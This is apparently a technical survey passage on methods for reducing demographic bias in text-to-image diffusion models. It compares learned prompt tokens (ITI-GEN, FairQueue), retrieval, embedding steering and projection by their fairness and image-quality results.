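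Retrieval alone would reintroduce the collection's bias, since the photographs closest to "engineer" may mostly show men. FairRAG therefore adds "with any age, gender, skin tone" to the search query, collects 250 candidates and draws 20 of them with weights that favour rare groups. For each of age, sex and skin tone, it counts how many of the groups present share a group's value and divides that count by the number of possible values. The group's weight is one divided by the sum of the three results. If sex were the only attribute and three of four candidate groups were male, each male group would have a weight of 1 / (3/2) = 0.67 and the female group 1 / (1/2) = 2, so men and women would be equally likely to be drawn. FairRAG also inserts "with age, gender and skin tone of:" before the photograph's token so that the generator copies those attributes.

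On the 80 professions, the learned tokens raised gender balance from 0.273 for unmodified Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 0.800, slightly above the 0.766 for naming the groups. The advantage over naming was larger for skin tone (0.416 against 0.334), as one would expect for an attribute that words describe poorly. Across all combinations of age, sex and skin tone, the score rose from 0.188 to 0.438, compared with 0.341 for naming. Even a perfect method could score only about 0.63 here, because 20 images cannot cover all 120 possible combinations.

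The retrieved photographs were more balanced than the pictures made from them. Their gender score was 0.902 and their skin tone score 0.526, so the generated images lost some of the photographs' attributes. FID improved from 85.3 to 51.8, but a version without the fairness steps did slightly better, at 49.4. Most of that gain probably comes from using real photographs as a guide rather than from the better balance. Small faces, hands and limbs still came out deformed in some images.

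Shrestha and colleagues criticise ITI-GEN for needing separate training for each new concept, whereas H works with any new photograph. The criticism is fair for someone who wants many unforeseen attributes, though five minutes of training per attribute is not much. FairRAG, however, needs a large collection of photographs labelled for age, sex and skin tone, and it works only for pictures of people. It adds about 0.2 seconds to the 2.8 seconds an image otherwise takes. The FairRAG experiments did not include ITI-GEN, so they do not show whether using a new photograph for each image gives better balance than a fixed set of learned tokens.

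## How learned tokens damage images and pick up the wrong attribute

ITI-GEN's near-zero divergences mean that its tokens put about the right number of people in each group, but side effects are still possible. A token for eyeglasses could also change the person's sex or distort the whole picture without changing the count of people with glasses. Two papers from 2024 found that both side effects occur.

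### Rerunning ITI-GEN

Gallo Fernández and colleagues reran ITI-GEN on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its published code and confirmed four of the five claims they tested. The tokens balanced single attributes, worked for landscapes as well as faces, carried over to similar prompts, and needed only a few dozen pictures and a few minutes of training. They also labelled the images by hand for 13 attributes, and the KL divergence from equal shares was below 0.04 for all except heavy make-up (0.11) and big noses (0.20).

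Tokens trained on "a headshot of a person" also diversified images of firefighters and doctors, but the images got worse. FID was 152.94 for firefighters and 157.6 for doctors, compared with 54.86 for ordinary headshots. Some of that gap probably isn't due to the tokens, because FID compares the output with real portraits of ordinary people, which don't look much like a firefighter in a helmet.

On ordinary headshots, ITI-GEN had a better FID than hard prompts with negative prompts (65.08), plain hard prompts (70.55) and the unmodified generator (78.34), but human judges did not share that ranking. With 714 pairs of images, their votes have a margin of error of about 3.7 points, so the 52.24% for plain hard prompts over ITI-GEN is effectively a tie, and the 56.58% for hard prompts with negative prompts is a small preference. The suspected cause of the disagreement is that CelebA, from which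 ITI-GEN learned its tokens, resembles the Flickr portraits used as the reference for FID.

The fifth claim, that ITI-GEN copes well with several attributes at once, did not hold up. The table gives the KL divergences.

| Attributes combined | ITI-GEN, original paper | ITI-GEN, rerun | Hard prompts, rerun | Hard prompts with negative prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and age | 0.0001 | 0.051 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
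| Sex, age and eyeglasses | 0.061 | 0.379 | 0.125 | 0.0005 |
| Sex, age, eyeglasses and smile | 0.094 | 0.356 | 0.033 | 0.0003 |

Four attributes give 16 combinations. A divergence of 0.356 is about what a set would have if only 11 of them appeared, in equal numbers. Old and young people looked almost the same, and many people who should have worn glasses had none. Negative prompts reduced the divergence to 0.0003.

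CLIP labelled these images, and some of the differences are noise. Counting one more attribute in the same set of images can never lower the divergence, yet it fell from the second row to the third for both ITI-GEN and plain hard prompts. Those rows come from different images, so a gap of a few hundredths means little. The jump when eyeglasses are added to sex and age is too large to be explained by this noise. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) also found it in *Fair Queue*, where they ran the same code with labels that came partly from people. Their fairness discrepancy for ITI-GEN was 0.039 for sex and age, and 0.257 once they added eyeglasses.

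ITI-GEN also takes much longer to train as attributes are added. It has few values to learn even for many attributes, but its training loop goes through every combination of categories for every reference picture. Each new yes-or-no attribute adds its own reference pictures and doubles the number of combinations, so going from one attribute to four means four times as many pictures and eight times as many combinations, or 32 times the work. Gallo Fernández and colleagues measured the training time and found that it grew exponentially.

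### When "bald" also means "male"

A proxy attribute is one a method changes by mistake because it appears together with the intended attribute in the training examples. ITI-GEN's tokens for baldness are the clearest case. In the images that Gallo Fernández and colleagues show, the "bald" tokens produced only men and the "not bald" tokens only women. The hand-counted divergence for baldness was nonetheless almost perfect, at 0.0002.

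When the tokens for baldness and sex were combined, ITI-GEN could not generate bald women. It had the same problem with women who had beards or mustaches. Hard prompts with negative prompts did produce bald women and women with mustaches, but sometimes failed to produce women with beards.

Most of the bald people in the reference pictures are men, and ITI-GEN's direction loss has no way of knowing that this is beside the point. The loss turns the difference between two prompts towards the difference between two average pictures. Suppose that baldness contributes a vector e to that difference, that being male contributes a vector g, and that the two simply add up. If the share of men is m₁ among the bald people and m₀ among the others, the difference between the averages is

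Δ_I = e + (m₁ − m₀) · g

With 95% men on one side and 40% on the other, this is e + 0.55g. The loss is lowest when the tokens reproduce both parts in that proportion, so they learn maleness along with baldness.

Gallo Fernández and colleagues tested this explanation with eyeglasses, an attribute that normally combines well with sex. They trained the eyeglasses tokens on three reference sets, keeping the full reference set for sex each time. The original set had men and women both with and without glasses, and ITI-GEN drew all four combinations correctly. In the second set, all the men wore glasses and none of the women did. The tokens then failed to learn glasses properly and picked up sex instead, so the prompts for women with glasses produced men. The third set contained only men, with and without glasses, and the tokens did learn glasses from it.

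The male-only result is the most useful for anyone collecting examples because it shows that matching the two sides in everything except the attribute matters more than having a diverse set. The tokens still learned what glasses look like on women from a set with no women, because women were missing from both sides. In the formula, m₁ and m₀ are both 1, so the unwanted term disappears.

Adding more reference images doesn't help if the mismatch remains, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the same lopsided difference. When Teo and colleagues increased the number of reference images for smiling from 200 to 2,000 per category, the fairness discrepancy rose from 0.124 to 0.127 and FID rose from 88.6 to 89.2.

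This also changes how to read a robustness test in the original paper, in which Zhang and colleagues trained tokens for sex on pictures of a single person per category and measured a divergence of 0.0002. The divergence is calculated only from the numbers of men and women, so it would have been just as low if the tokens had also learned a difference in age or hair length between the one man and the one woman. In another variant, they had only photographs of women and used pictures from the generator itself as the other category. Those two sets also differ in whatever distinguishes a real photograph from a generated one.

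Gallo Fernández and colleagues also found unwanted changes when they combined ITI-GEN's age tokens with ControlNet, an add-on that makes the generator follow a given pose or outline. The tokens changed the age of "a famous woman", but sometimes also her hair colour, clothes or skin tone. Hou and colleagues first tried a fixed gender token, but it altered what the generator drew for the word "chief". They thought the training did too little to specify what the token should capture, so they added their anchor loss.

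### Learned tokens or negative prompts

Negative prompts require no training or reference images, so they can't learn a proxy from such images in place of the intended attribute. This makes them a strong option for attributes that have a name.

In the reproduction, Gallo Fernández and colleagues compared ITI-GEN with hard prompts that include negative prompts on all 40 CelebA attributes. Based on CLIP's labels, negative prompting had the lower divergence on 31 attributes and ITI-GEN on seven, with two ties. Some gaps were very large, as with earrings (0.0004 for negative prompting and 0.422 for ITI-GEN) and lipstick (0.00005 and 0.326). ITI-GEN did better on a slightly open mouth, with 0.0002 against 0.111 for negative prompting, and on "no beard", where negative prompting fails.

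The count of 31 to seven probably overstates negative prompts' lead over ITI-GEN, because CLIP made serious errors on ITI-GEN's images. Gallo Fernández and colleagues published hand counts for ITI-GEN only. These lowered its divergence from 0.092 to 0.036 for grey hair and from 0.232 to 0.020 for black hair. Negative prompts still had lower divergence for both hair colours, but by a much smaller margin.

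Learned tokens keep a clear advantage for attributes that are hard to put into words, such as the third of six skin tones, which no negative prompt can specify. Gallo Fernández and colleagues therefore combined the methods. They added ITI-GEN's tokens for age and skin tone to the end of the ordinary prompt and handled eyeglasses through the wording and the negative prompt. The divergence was close to zero, and the FID was comparable to ITI-GEN's own. Combining the methods also keeps training short, since each attribute handled in words halves the number of combinations the tokens have to cover.

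### Finding the damage in the early steps

Teo and colleagues found that a moderate number of ITI-GEN's images were plainly broken. Some prompts for a headshot of a person produced a dog, several half-formed faces or a vague cartoon.

To find out why, they needed good pictures for comparison. They chose smiling and high cheekbones because hard prompts for these produced the right category about 98% of the time, compared with 2.4% for "no/without eyeglasses". In CLIP's embedding space, the direction from pictures of unsmiling people to pictures of smiling people differed considerably from the direction between the two hard prompts. The direction between ITI-GEN's learned prompts matched that of the pictures almost exactly.

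They attribute this to the tokens absorbing other differences between photographs of smiling and unsmiling people, such as pose, hairstyle and accessories. The same mechanism turned "bald" into "male", but here the extra content is a mix of features with no single name.

Next, they looked at the cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each token acts on each part of the picture. With a hard prompt, the word "smiling" acted mostly on the mouth. ITI-GEN's tokens acted on the background or on scattered patches. Teo and colleagues measured the scatter as

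μ = Σ [(x − x̄)² + (y − ȳ)²] · m(x, y)

where m(x, y) is the token's attention at each point, scaled to sum to 1, and (x̄, ȳ) is its centre. If the attention falls equally on two points that are 2 pixels apart, μ is 1. If they are 20 pixels apart, μ is 100. Over 500 generated images, the values tended to be higher for ITI-GEN's tokens than for the matching words.

Words such as "of" and "a" also affected the image more strongly than usual. The learned tokens come last in the prompt, so they cannot have changed these words' vectors, and the effect must arise inside the generator. Teo and colleagues point to two mechanisms. The softmax divides attention among all the tokens, so a change in one affects the rest. Every token also shapes the partly generated image, which the next step uses to compute its queries.

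Two prompt-switching experiments then showed that ITI-GEN's learned tokens do their damage in the early denoising steps. In the first, the generator used ITI-GEN's prompt for the early steps and the hard prompt for the rest. The images were still damaged, even though the hard prompt controlled most of the process. In the second, the generator used the hard prompt first and ITI-GEN's prompt afterwards. The layout of the face formed normally, and the learned tokens then acted on the right regions and added the smile.

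The timing is well supported, but it is less certain that unrelated content in the reference pictures causes the damage. Teo and colleagues also found that ITI-GEN's prompts lie far from ordinary prompts in the embedding space, and that distance might disturb the first steps regardless of what the prompts encode. ITI-GEN's consistency loss is meant to limit the distance, but when Teo and colleagues tried to pull the prompts closer, fairness got worse. Training on pairs of pictures that differ only in the smile would separate the two explanations. Teo and colleagues suggest that such pairs may be necessary but think they would be hard to collect at scale. Zhang and colleagues' own results fit the unrelated-content explanation, since they got their best FID from computer-generated faces on clean backgrounds, which contain less unrelated content.

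### Starting with the plain prompt

Teo and colleagues' repair, FairQueue, keeps ITI-GEN's tokens but introduces them later. For the first 10 of 50 steps, the generator receives only the plain prompt, such as "a headshot of a person". From step 11, it receives ITI-GEN's prompt. Teo and colleagues don't use a hard prompt in the first 10 steps because many attributes have no reliable one.

Because the tokens now have less time to affect the image, FairQueue also multiplies their attention weights by 10. For example, a weight of 0.05 at some point in the image becomes 0.5.

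Delaying the tokens and amplifying them are both necessary to improve fairness and image quality together. In a test on smiling, ITI-GEN alone had a fairness discrepancy of 0.124 and an FID of 88.6. Delaying the tokens without amplifying them improved FID to 80.2 but raised the discrepancy to 0.145. Amplifying them without the delay reduced the discrepancy to 0.050, the lowest of the four results, but left FID at 89.4, and some of the smiling faces were cartoons. Doing both gave a discrepancy of 0.069 and an FID of 80.0. Switching to the tokens later than a fifth of the way through generation made the balance significantly worse, and amplifying them by more than a factor of 10 damaged the images again.

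The next table compares ITI-GEN with FairQueue on the same learned tokens and the same starting noise. Lower is better in every column. DreamSim is given as a distance here, so a low value means the picture stayed close to what the plain prompt would have produced.

| Attribute | Discrepancy, ITI-GEN | Discrepancy, FairQueue | FID, ITI-GEN | FID, FairQueue | DreamSim, ITI-GEN | DreamSim, FairQueue |
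|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cheekbones | 0.318 | 0.005 | 86.4 | 79.7 | 0.538 | 0.330 |
| Smiling | 0.124 | 0.069 | 88.6 | 80.0 | 0.557 | 0.284 |
| Sex | 0.006 | 0.006 | 78.9 | 78.3 | 0.337 | 0.308 |
| Young or old | 0.013 | 0.016 | 82.9 | 75.3 | 0.552 | 0.370 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.014 | 0.025 | 83.5 | 79.4 | 0.486 | 0.391 |
| Sex, age and eyeglasses | 0.257 | 0.208 | 65.2 | 61.5 | 0.475 | 0.360 |
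| Sex, age, eyeglasses and smile | 0.190 | 0.168 | 65.5 | 60.8 | 0.475 | 0.379 |

FairQueue greatly improved the balance for high cheekbones, from a split of about 72–28 to almost exactly even. Sex was already balanced. For eyeglasses FairQueue did slightly worse, with a split of roughly 52–48 instead of 51–49. The images benefited more consistently, staying closer to the originals for every attribute. For age, FairQueue lowered the DreamSim distance by a third without improving balance.

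Human judges also preferred FairQueue's pictures, in 98.7% of comparisons for smiling and 97.3% for high cheekbones, but in only 67% for sex and 62% for age. This suggests that how much ITI-GEN damages images depends heavily on the attribute. The tokens for sex, which matter most for debiasing, were among the least harmful.

The judges also labelled the images, and their labels showed a smaller improvement for high cheekbones, from 0.144 to 0.021. The large figure in the table may be partly due to the classifier, since high cheekbones are hard to judge in a broken image.

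FairQueue helps much less when several attributes are combined. With sex, age and eyeglasses together, the discrepancy fell only from 0.257 to 0.208. Teo and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens can still change attributes they shouldn't. This is expected because the method reuses ITI-GEN's tokens unchanged. If those tokens associate baldness with men, delaying their use by ten steps won't remove the association.

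### Timing in later methods and newer generators

FairQueue depends on a compromise. Learned tokens do the most harm in the early steps because those steps fix the layout of the picture, but those steps also largely determine who the person is. The same conflict appears in later work on other methods.

Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, adjust the prompt embedding while Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates an image, using CLIP to check a preview of the finished image. In their examples, adjustments between 10% and 50% of the way through changed the person coherently, while those in the second half mostly changed local details. Repeated adjustments reduced their measure of gender imbalance from the unmodified generator's 0.82 to 0.29, but a single early adjustment reduced it only to 0.81. FairQueue also applies its tokens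 repeatedly, keeping them in place for the remaining 40 steps.

*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* provides the best evidence from newer generators. It adds a separate demographic direction for each person in a group picture. On FLUX.1-dev, with 21 steps, starting at step 2 changed people's sex and race most reliably but harmed the background and the look of the image, while starting at step 6 left too little time to change them. The best compromise was step 4, about a fifth of the way through, which is also about when FairQueue switches prompts.

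The match is partly a coincidence. The group-picture method has to find each person in the generator's attention maps before it can change them, and at step 2 those maps are still too crude. Its early damage therefore comes from badly placed changes, and doesn't confirm that learned tokens would distort a FLUX image. Hou and colleagues also delayed their race token, until after 10 of 25 steps, but they did so because it gave a better balance among six groups.

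When Hou and colleagues compared ITI-GEN with AITTI, they saw little sign of general damage. FID was 278.21 with ITI-GEN's tokens for sex and 281.12 without them. CLIP similarity, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell only slightly with the tokens for sex, but it fell from 0.282 to 0.268 with those for skin tone and to 0.265 with those for age. This fits the human preferences in Teo and colleagues' study, where the tokens for sex also did less harm than most.

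In a test by Fu and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 3, ITI-GEN and FairQueue produced a much less even mix of men and women than hard prompts did. Part of the reason may be that FairQueue amplifies tokens in a separate cross-attention step, which Stable Diffusion 3 no longer has.

Teo and colleagues argue that newer generators still need learned tokens, because hard prompts continue to fail on Stable Diffusion 3. They measured a discrepancy of 0.670 for eyeglasses, equivalent to about 97 in 100 images falling in the same category, and 0.580 for pale skin. But their hard prompts asked for a person "without eyeglasses" or "without pale skin". They did not try negative prompts, which had solved the eyeglasses problem on Stable Diffusion 1.4, or the words "dark skin", which had worked on that model as the opposite of "pale skin".

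## Adding a demographic direction to the prompt embedding

Finding learned tokens takes example pictures and a few minutes of training. A demographic direction needs neither, because a program can compute it from ordinary prompts. The program then adds it to the prompt embedding:

e′ = e + α · v

Here e is the prompt embedding, v is the direction and α is the steering strength, which sets how far the embedding moves. The program stores one direction per group and picks one at random for each image, with probabilities set to the target proportions. As with ITI-GEN's tokens, the images match those proportions only if each direction reliably produces its group.

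Sambandham and Schön call this method Embedding Arithmetic. They tested it on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, adding the direction to the pooled CLIP vector.

### Computing a direction from ordinary prompts

To find the "female" direction, the program encodes "a photo of a doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" and subtracts the first vector from the second. It repeats this for ten professions (interior designer, doctor, engineer, teacher, childcare worker, clergy, police officer, CEO, artist and mechanic) and averages the differences:

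v = (1/10) · Σ [E("female X") − E("X")]

where E is the text encoder and the sum runs over the professions X. Dividing v by its own length gives it length 1, so α alone sets the size of the shift.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the direction were averaged over only two professions. If "female" changes "doctor" by (0.1, 0.3) and "mechanic" by (0.3, 0.3), the average change is (0.2, 0.3), and scaling it to length 1 gives about (0.55, 0.83). Adding this direction at a strength of 0.5 to the embedding of "carpenter", (0.4, 0.1), gives about (0.68, 0.52).

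The generator doesn't run during this calculation. Sambandham and Schön stored 14 directions: two for sex, four for race (white, Black, Asian and Indian) and eight for combinations such as "Black female".

Averaging over professions was essential. Directions computed from "mechanic" alone left 96% of carpenters male, and directions computed from "childcare worker" alone left 85% of flight attendants female. Averaging over four varied professions was enough to even out the gender split. Sambandham and Schön still used ten because the larger set preserved the profession more consistently. They attribute this to noise from individual professions averaging out.

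### Directions overlap

Sambandham and Schön found considerable overlap between the directions for different attributes. The directions for different races were positively correlated, and so were those for "male" and "female", which one might expect to be opposites. If the encoder stored each attribute separately, the directions would be at right angles, with a cosine near zero.

They suggest that "male" and "female" share a component such as "human subject". This is plausible, because both directions start from the neutral prompt, and adding either word makes the prompt more specific about a person. Let c be the shared part and g the part that distinguishes the sexes, at right angles to c. If "male" is c + g and "female" is c − g, their cosine is

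(‖c‖² − ‖g‖²) / (‖c‖² + ‖g‖²)

The cosine between the "male" direction, c + g, and the "female" direction, c − g, is positive whenever the shared part c is longer than g. If c is twice as long as g, the cosine is (4 − 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6. Subtracting "male" gives −c − g, which also moves away from the shared part, so it isn't equivalent to adding "female". Storing a separate direction for each group avoids this problem.

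Single-attribute directions combine well. Sambandham and Schön compared the sum of the "Black" and "female" directions with the direction computed from "Black female" prompts, and did the same for the other combinations. The cosine similarities were all above 0.87, which corresponds to angles of about 30 degrees or less. In sets of 100 images, the two versions produced the intended group at rates within 3% of each other for most combinations. Indian women were an exception, possibly because the classifier made more errors on them. A program could therefore use only the six single-attribute directions and add them as needed.

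### How far to push

To find a usable steering strength, Sambandham and Schön increased α from 0 to 5 for two professions outside the ten. Pictures of carpenters changed from men to women at about 0.75, and pictures of nurses, which are more strongly biased, changed from women to men at about 1.5. The profession stayed recognisable through both changes, but the question-answering score for profession fell sharply above 3, and by 4 the example pictures no longer showed the profession.

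Sambandham and Schön conclude that the embedding space is "locally linear". Their evidence shows only that the classifier's confidence in the target sex rises steadily with α, which would also happen along a curve. The steady rise is what matters for choosing a strength, and the usable range is roughly 0.75 to 3 for carpenters and 1.5 to 3 for nurses.

If the shift is too strong, the pictures can also stop showing the intended demographic group. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, a later paper by the same researchers, reports results at different strengths for FLUX pictures of two or three people. At a strength of 2.5, 72% of people had the assigned race, but at 3.5 only 44% did, and the pictures looked much worse. That method multiplies the effect of the shift by four, so its limits don't carry over directly to Embedding Arithmetic.

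Other methods add directions inside the generator instead of to the prompt embedding. *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) learns them in the denoising network's internal features. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) adds them to the output of cross-attention and sets their strength separately for each layer.

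### Results on single portraits

For the main test, Sambandham and Schön fixed the strength at 1.25 and generated 100 portraits for each of four professions. They describe all four as unseen, but "mechanic" is among the ten professions used to derive the directions, so only the other three test whether the directions transfer to new professions.

The table gives entropy for sex and race, where 1 means equal shares, and "coherence", the paper's question-answering score for the profession. "Sex only" uses the two directions for sex, and "combined" uses the eight for sex and race together.

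| Model and profession | Sex, unmodified | Sex, sex only | Sex, combined | Race, unmodified | Race, combined | Coherence, unmodified | Coherence, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, firefighter | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| FLUX, mechanic | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| FLUX, flight attendant | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
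| FLUX, nurse | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| SD 3.5, firefighter | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| SD 3.5, mechanic | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| SD 3.5, flight attendant | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| SD 3.5, nurse | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The combined directions brought the sexes almost exactly into balance in five of the eight cases and made race far more even in all eight. The sex-only directions didn't help with race, and for FLUX firefighters, race entropy fell from 0.17 to 0.08.

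Using one strength for everything works poorly for nurses and flight attendants. An entropy of 0.68 for FLUX nurses corresponds to about 18 men in 100 images, assuming women were still the majority. About half the images received a male direction, so only around a third of those changed. The strength of 1.25 is below the 1.5 at which nurses changed sex in the sweep, and a combined direction of the same length has to change race as well as sex. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the same calculation gives about 12 male flight attendants in 100 with the combined directions and 8 with the sex-only ones.

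In most cases, the images still depicted the profession well. The largest fall in coherence was for mechanics on Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 0.69 to 0.61. On FLUX, the score for mechanics fell from 0.64 to 0.60, compared with 0.52 for debiasVL, a baseline that uses projection, and 0.55 for Concept Algebra, which intervenes in the noise prediction. Both baselines were also less reliable at balancing the sexes. On FLUX, debiasVL made every nurse female, and Concept Algebra lowered the balance for flight attendants from 0.41 to 0.24. Sambandham and Schön had to adapt both methods to these generators, which may have weakened them.

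Embedding Arithmetic adds almost nothing to the running time. In the later paper's measurements on FLUX, generating an image took 7.9 seconds with the added direction and 7.8 without it.

### Recomputing the shift for each image

Text Embedding Steering, which Kim and colleagues tested on Stable Diffusion 2.1, avoids the problem of a fixed strength by adjusting the shift for each image. It starts with no shift, monitors the image as it forms, and adds only as much shift as necessary.

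At each step between 10% and 50% of the way through generation, CLIP compares a preview of the finished picture with a description of the target group, such as "a male person", and with the opposite description. If the two similarities are s₁ and s₂, the attribute loss is

L_attr = −ln [exp(s₁/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ))]

where τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to the difference. With τ = 0.01, for example, similarities of 0.22 to the target and 0.25 to the opposite give a loss of about 3.05. If the two values trade places, it falls to 0.05. Once the preview clearly shows the target group, this term has little left to correct.

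Two more terms limit changes to the rest of the picture. One is 1 minus the similarity between the preview and the original prompt, and the other is the squared length of the shift. The program calculates how small changes to the embedding affect the weighted sum of all three terms, then moves the embedding in the direction that lowers the sum.

The prompt term did the most to preserve the profession. With the attribute loss alone, the CLIP score for how well the image matched the prompt was 28.68, below the unmodified generator's 29.86. Adding the length penalty did not change the score, but adding the prompt term as well raised it to 30.13. This score may overstate the recovery, because CLIP is also used to guide the image.

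The method also changes fewer images than it would if it assigned target genders at random. It makes a quick preview from each noise sample, uses CLIP to rank the previews by how male or female they look, and assigns one half of the ranking to each gender. Suppose the generator would draw 90 men and 10 women. Random assignment would change about 50 images, turning 45 men into women and 5 women into men. Splitting the ranking changes only 40, because all ten women can stay women. But ranking requires a batch of images, so it doesn't help when a user asks for only one.

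Kim and colleagues counted the groups with FairFace, not CLIP. Across six professions, their measure of imbalance fell from 0.85 to 0.26 for sex and from 0.63 to 0.15 for race. LightFair, which adjusts the text encoder, reached 0.33 for sex and 0.40 for race. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, sex imbalance fell from 0.73 to 0.09, compared with 0.39 for ITI-GEN.

Kim and colleagues also report that the method works with a different prompt template, but the size of that improvement is uncertain. Their figures for the unmodified Stable Diffusion 2.1 in that test are identical to those they give elsewhere for version 1.5, so one set is probably a copying error.

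With this method, an image took 37.29 seconds instead of 3.19 on an RTX 4090 graphics card, and peak memory use rose from 3.59 to 9.87 gigabytes. Nearly all of the extra time comes from the repeated CLIP comparisons and embedding updates, while the ranking previews add less than a second per image. No experiment has compared Text Embedding Steering with Embedding Arithmetic on the same generator, so it isn't clear how much of the extra time a well-chosen fixed strength would save.

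### Shifting a single word

*DebFilter* (Lee and Kim, 2026) adds a fixed vector only to the embedding of the word for the person, such as "doctor". It calculates this vector from the generator's response to the prompts, not from the text encoder alone.

Take "a person who works as a doctor" and a version of the prompt that specifies a woman. In each cross-attention layer, Lee and Kim keep the neutral prompt's attention weights and all its other values, and solve for the value vector at "doctor" that would bring the layer's output closest to the one from the explicit prompt:

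minimise over v: Σᵢ ‖wᵢₘ · v − (tᵢ − Σⱼ≠ₘ wᵢⱼ · vⱼ)‖²

Here m is the position of "doctor", wᵢⱼ is the attention that image location i gives to token j, and tᵢ is the output under the explicit prompt. A second regression finds the single token embedding that best reproduces these values across all 16 layers. The program does this for the first two denoising steps, averages the results, and subtracts the original embedding. The stored shift is the average of this difference over "CEO", "firefighter" and "driver".

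When generating images, the program adds this shift to the prompt embedding for a chosen fraction of them. Lee and Kim don't report the time per image, but adding a stored vector should take almost no time.

They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 120 images per occupation, labelled by CLIP, and measured the gap between the shares of men and women. For the 54 occupations they pushed towards women, the average gap fell from 0.78 to 0.19. Reversing the vector's sign to push 30 occupations towards men worked much less well, and the average gap fell only from 0.51 to 0.38. The gap closed almost completely for nurses (from 0.95 to 0.05), barely changed for secretaries (from 1.00 to 0.87), and grew for 12 occupations. A shorter table in the paper gives better figures for three of those 12, including dentists.

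Many of the increases occur because the method pushes half the images in one direction and leaves the rest alone. If a share f of the original images show women and the push towards men always works, the new share of women is f/2, which is an even split only if every original image showed a woman. The original gap for accountants was only 0.10. Halving the share of women in a balanced set produces a gap of 0.50, and the measured gap after the push was 0.57. Embedding Arithmetic avoids this problem by giving every image a direction, so the starting proportions don't matter as long as the directions work. Lee and Kim point out that a user can measure the starting proportions first and use them to choose what fraction of the images to push.

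That explanation doesn't cover secretaries, receptionists or housekeepers, who remained almost all female. For them the reversed vector was too weak or pointed in a poor direction. A vector from the neutral prompt towards "female" may contain a shared part as well as the part for sex, as in Embedding Arithmetic, and reversing the vector's sign reverses both.

### Pictures of several people

The pooled vector affects the whole image, so adding a direction to it shifts everyone in the image the same way. Suppose a program makes 100 pictures of "four nurses", adding the male direction to half of them and the female direction to the rest. If the directions always work, 50 pictures show four men and 50 show four women. The set contains 200 men and 200 women, but no picture shows men and women together.

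The later paper measured this effect on 4,500 images of two to four people in 30 occupations. On FLUX, Embedding Arithmetic greatly improved the overall balance of races: one group made up about 81% of all the people without it, while every group's share was within six percentage points of 25% with it. But variety within each picture, measured as entropy over eight combinations of sex and race, fell from 0.524 to 0.285 on FLUX and from 0.549 to 0.319 on Stable Diffusion 3.5. These images would still score well on a balance measure that pools all the faces.

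The shift also made images match the prompt less closely here than in the portraits. CLIP similarity fell from 0.321 to 0.236 on FLUX but hardly changed on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

Some commercial systems already draw fairly mixed groups. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) found that GPT Image 2 showed no significant bias toward men in pictures of several people, and that Imagen 4's bias was much smaller in these pictures than in pictures of one person. Both systems usually varied skin tone within a group. Applying a single demographic shift to the whole picture could remove this variety.

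A global shift also can't make the doctor a woman and the nurse a man in the same picture, but shifts to individual words can. Lee and Kim added their vector to "doctor" and subtracted it from "nurse", and their example pictures show the sexes reversed with the layout intact. *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions* (2024) had computed directions much as Embedding Arithmetic does, by averaging differences between contrasting prompts, but only at the noun. Adding one of these directions to "woman" in a longer prompt mostly left the rest of the picture unchanged, though some of these simple directions also altered unrelated things, such as which way a car faced.

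Word-level shifts depend on the generator linking each word to the right person, which Stable Diffusion often fails to do. They also don't solve the problem of prompts like "four nurses", where one word stands for all four people.

Spatially Gated Steering, the later paper's own method, handles this case by giving each person a separate direction, drawn at random, after a small trained network has located everyone in the picture. For six of FLUX's 21 steps, the generator makes one ordinary prediction u and one prediction uᵢ for each person i, using that person's direction. The program combines them as

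u′ = u + 4 · Σᵢ (uᵢ − u) · Mᵢ

where the mask Mᵢ is 1 inside the area of person i and 0 elsewhere. Each direction therefore acts directly on one person only.

This raised variety within FLUX pictures to 0.794 and kept CLIP similarity at 0.318. In a comparison with Embedding Arithmetic, 65 raters favoured its pictures in about 90% of judgements on diversity and 89% on matching the prompt. Overall balance was less impressive, as the split between men and women remained roughly 75 to 25. The race score for FLUX means that either one group still made up about 47% of the people or another made up less than 3%.

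The extra predictions take time, 12.3 seconds for a picture of two people and 16.8 for four. Accuracy also falls as the number of people rises. In one test, 84% of people in pairs had the race that the program assigned to them, compared with 64% in groups of four. More accurate masks raised the figure for groups of four only to 70%, so inaccurate masks explain only part of the drop.

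## Removing demographic information from the prompt embedding

A demographic direction pushes each image towards a group that the program has selected. Projection methods instead remove from the prompt embedding the information that distinguishes the groups. If the embedding of "a photo of a doctor" is biased towards men, removing that bias should stop the prompt from favouring either sex. This doesn't guarantee that half the generated doctors will be women, and in experiments the split is usually uneven.

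### Projection

For a direction v of length 1, projection subtracts the part of the embedding that lies along v:

e′ = e − (e · v) · v

Take e = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0). The dot product is 3, so the program subtracts (3, 0), and (0, 4) remains. The embedding (−2, 4) would end up at the same point, so whatever the first number encoded is gone. To remove several directions at once, one puts them in the columns of a matrix A and multiplies the embedding by

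P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

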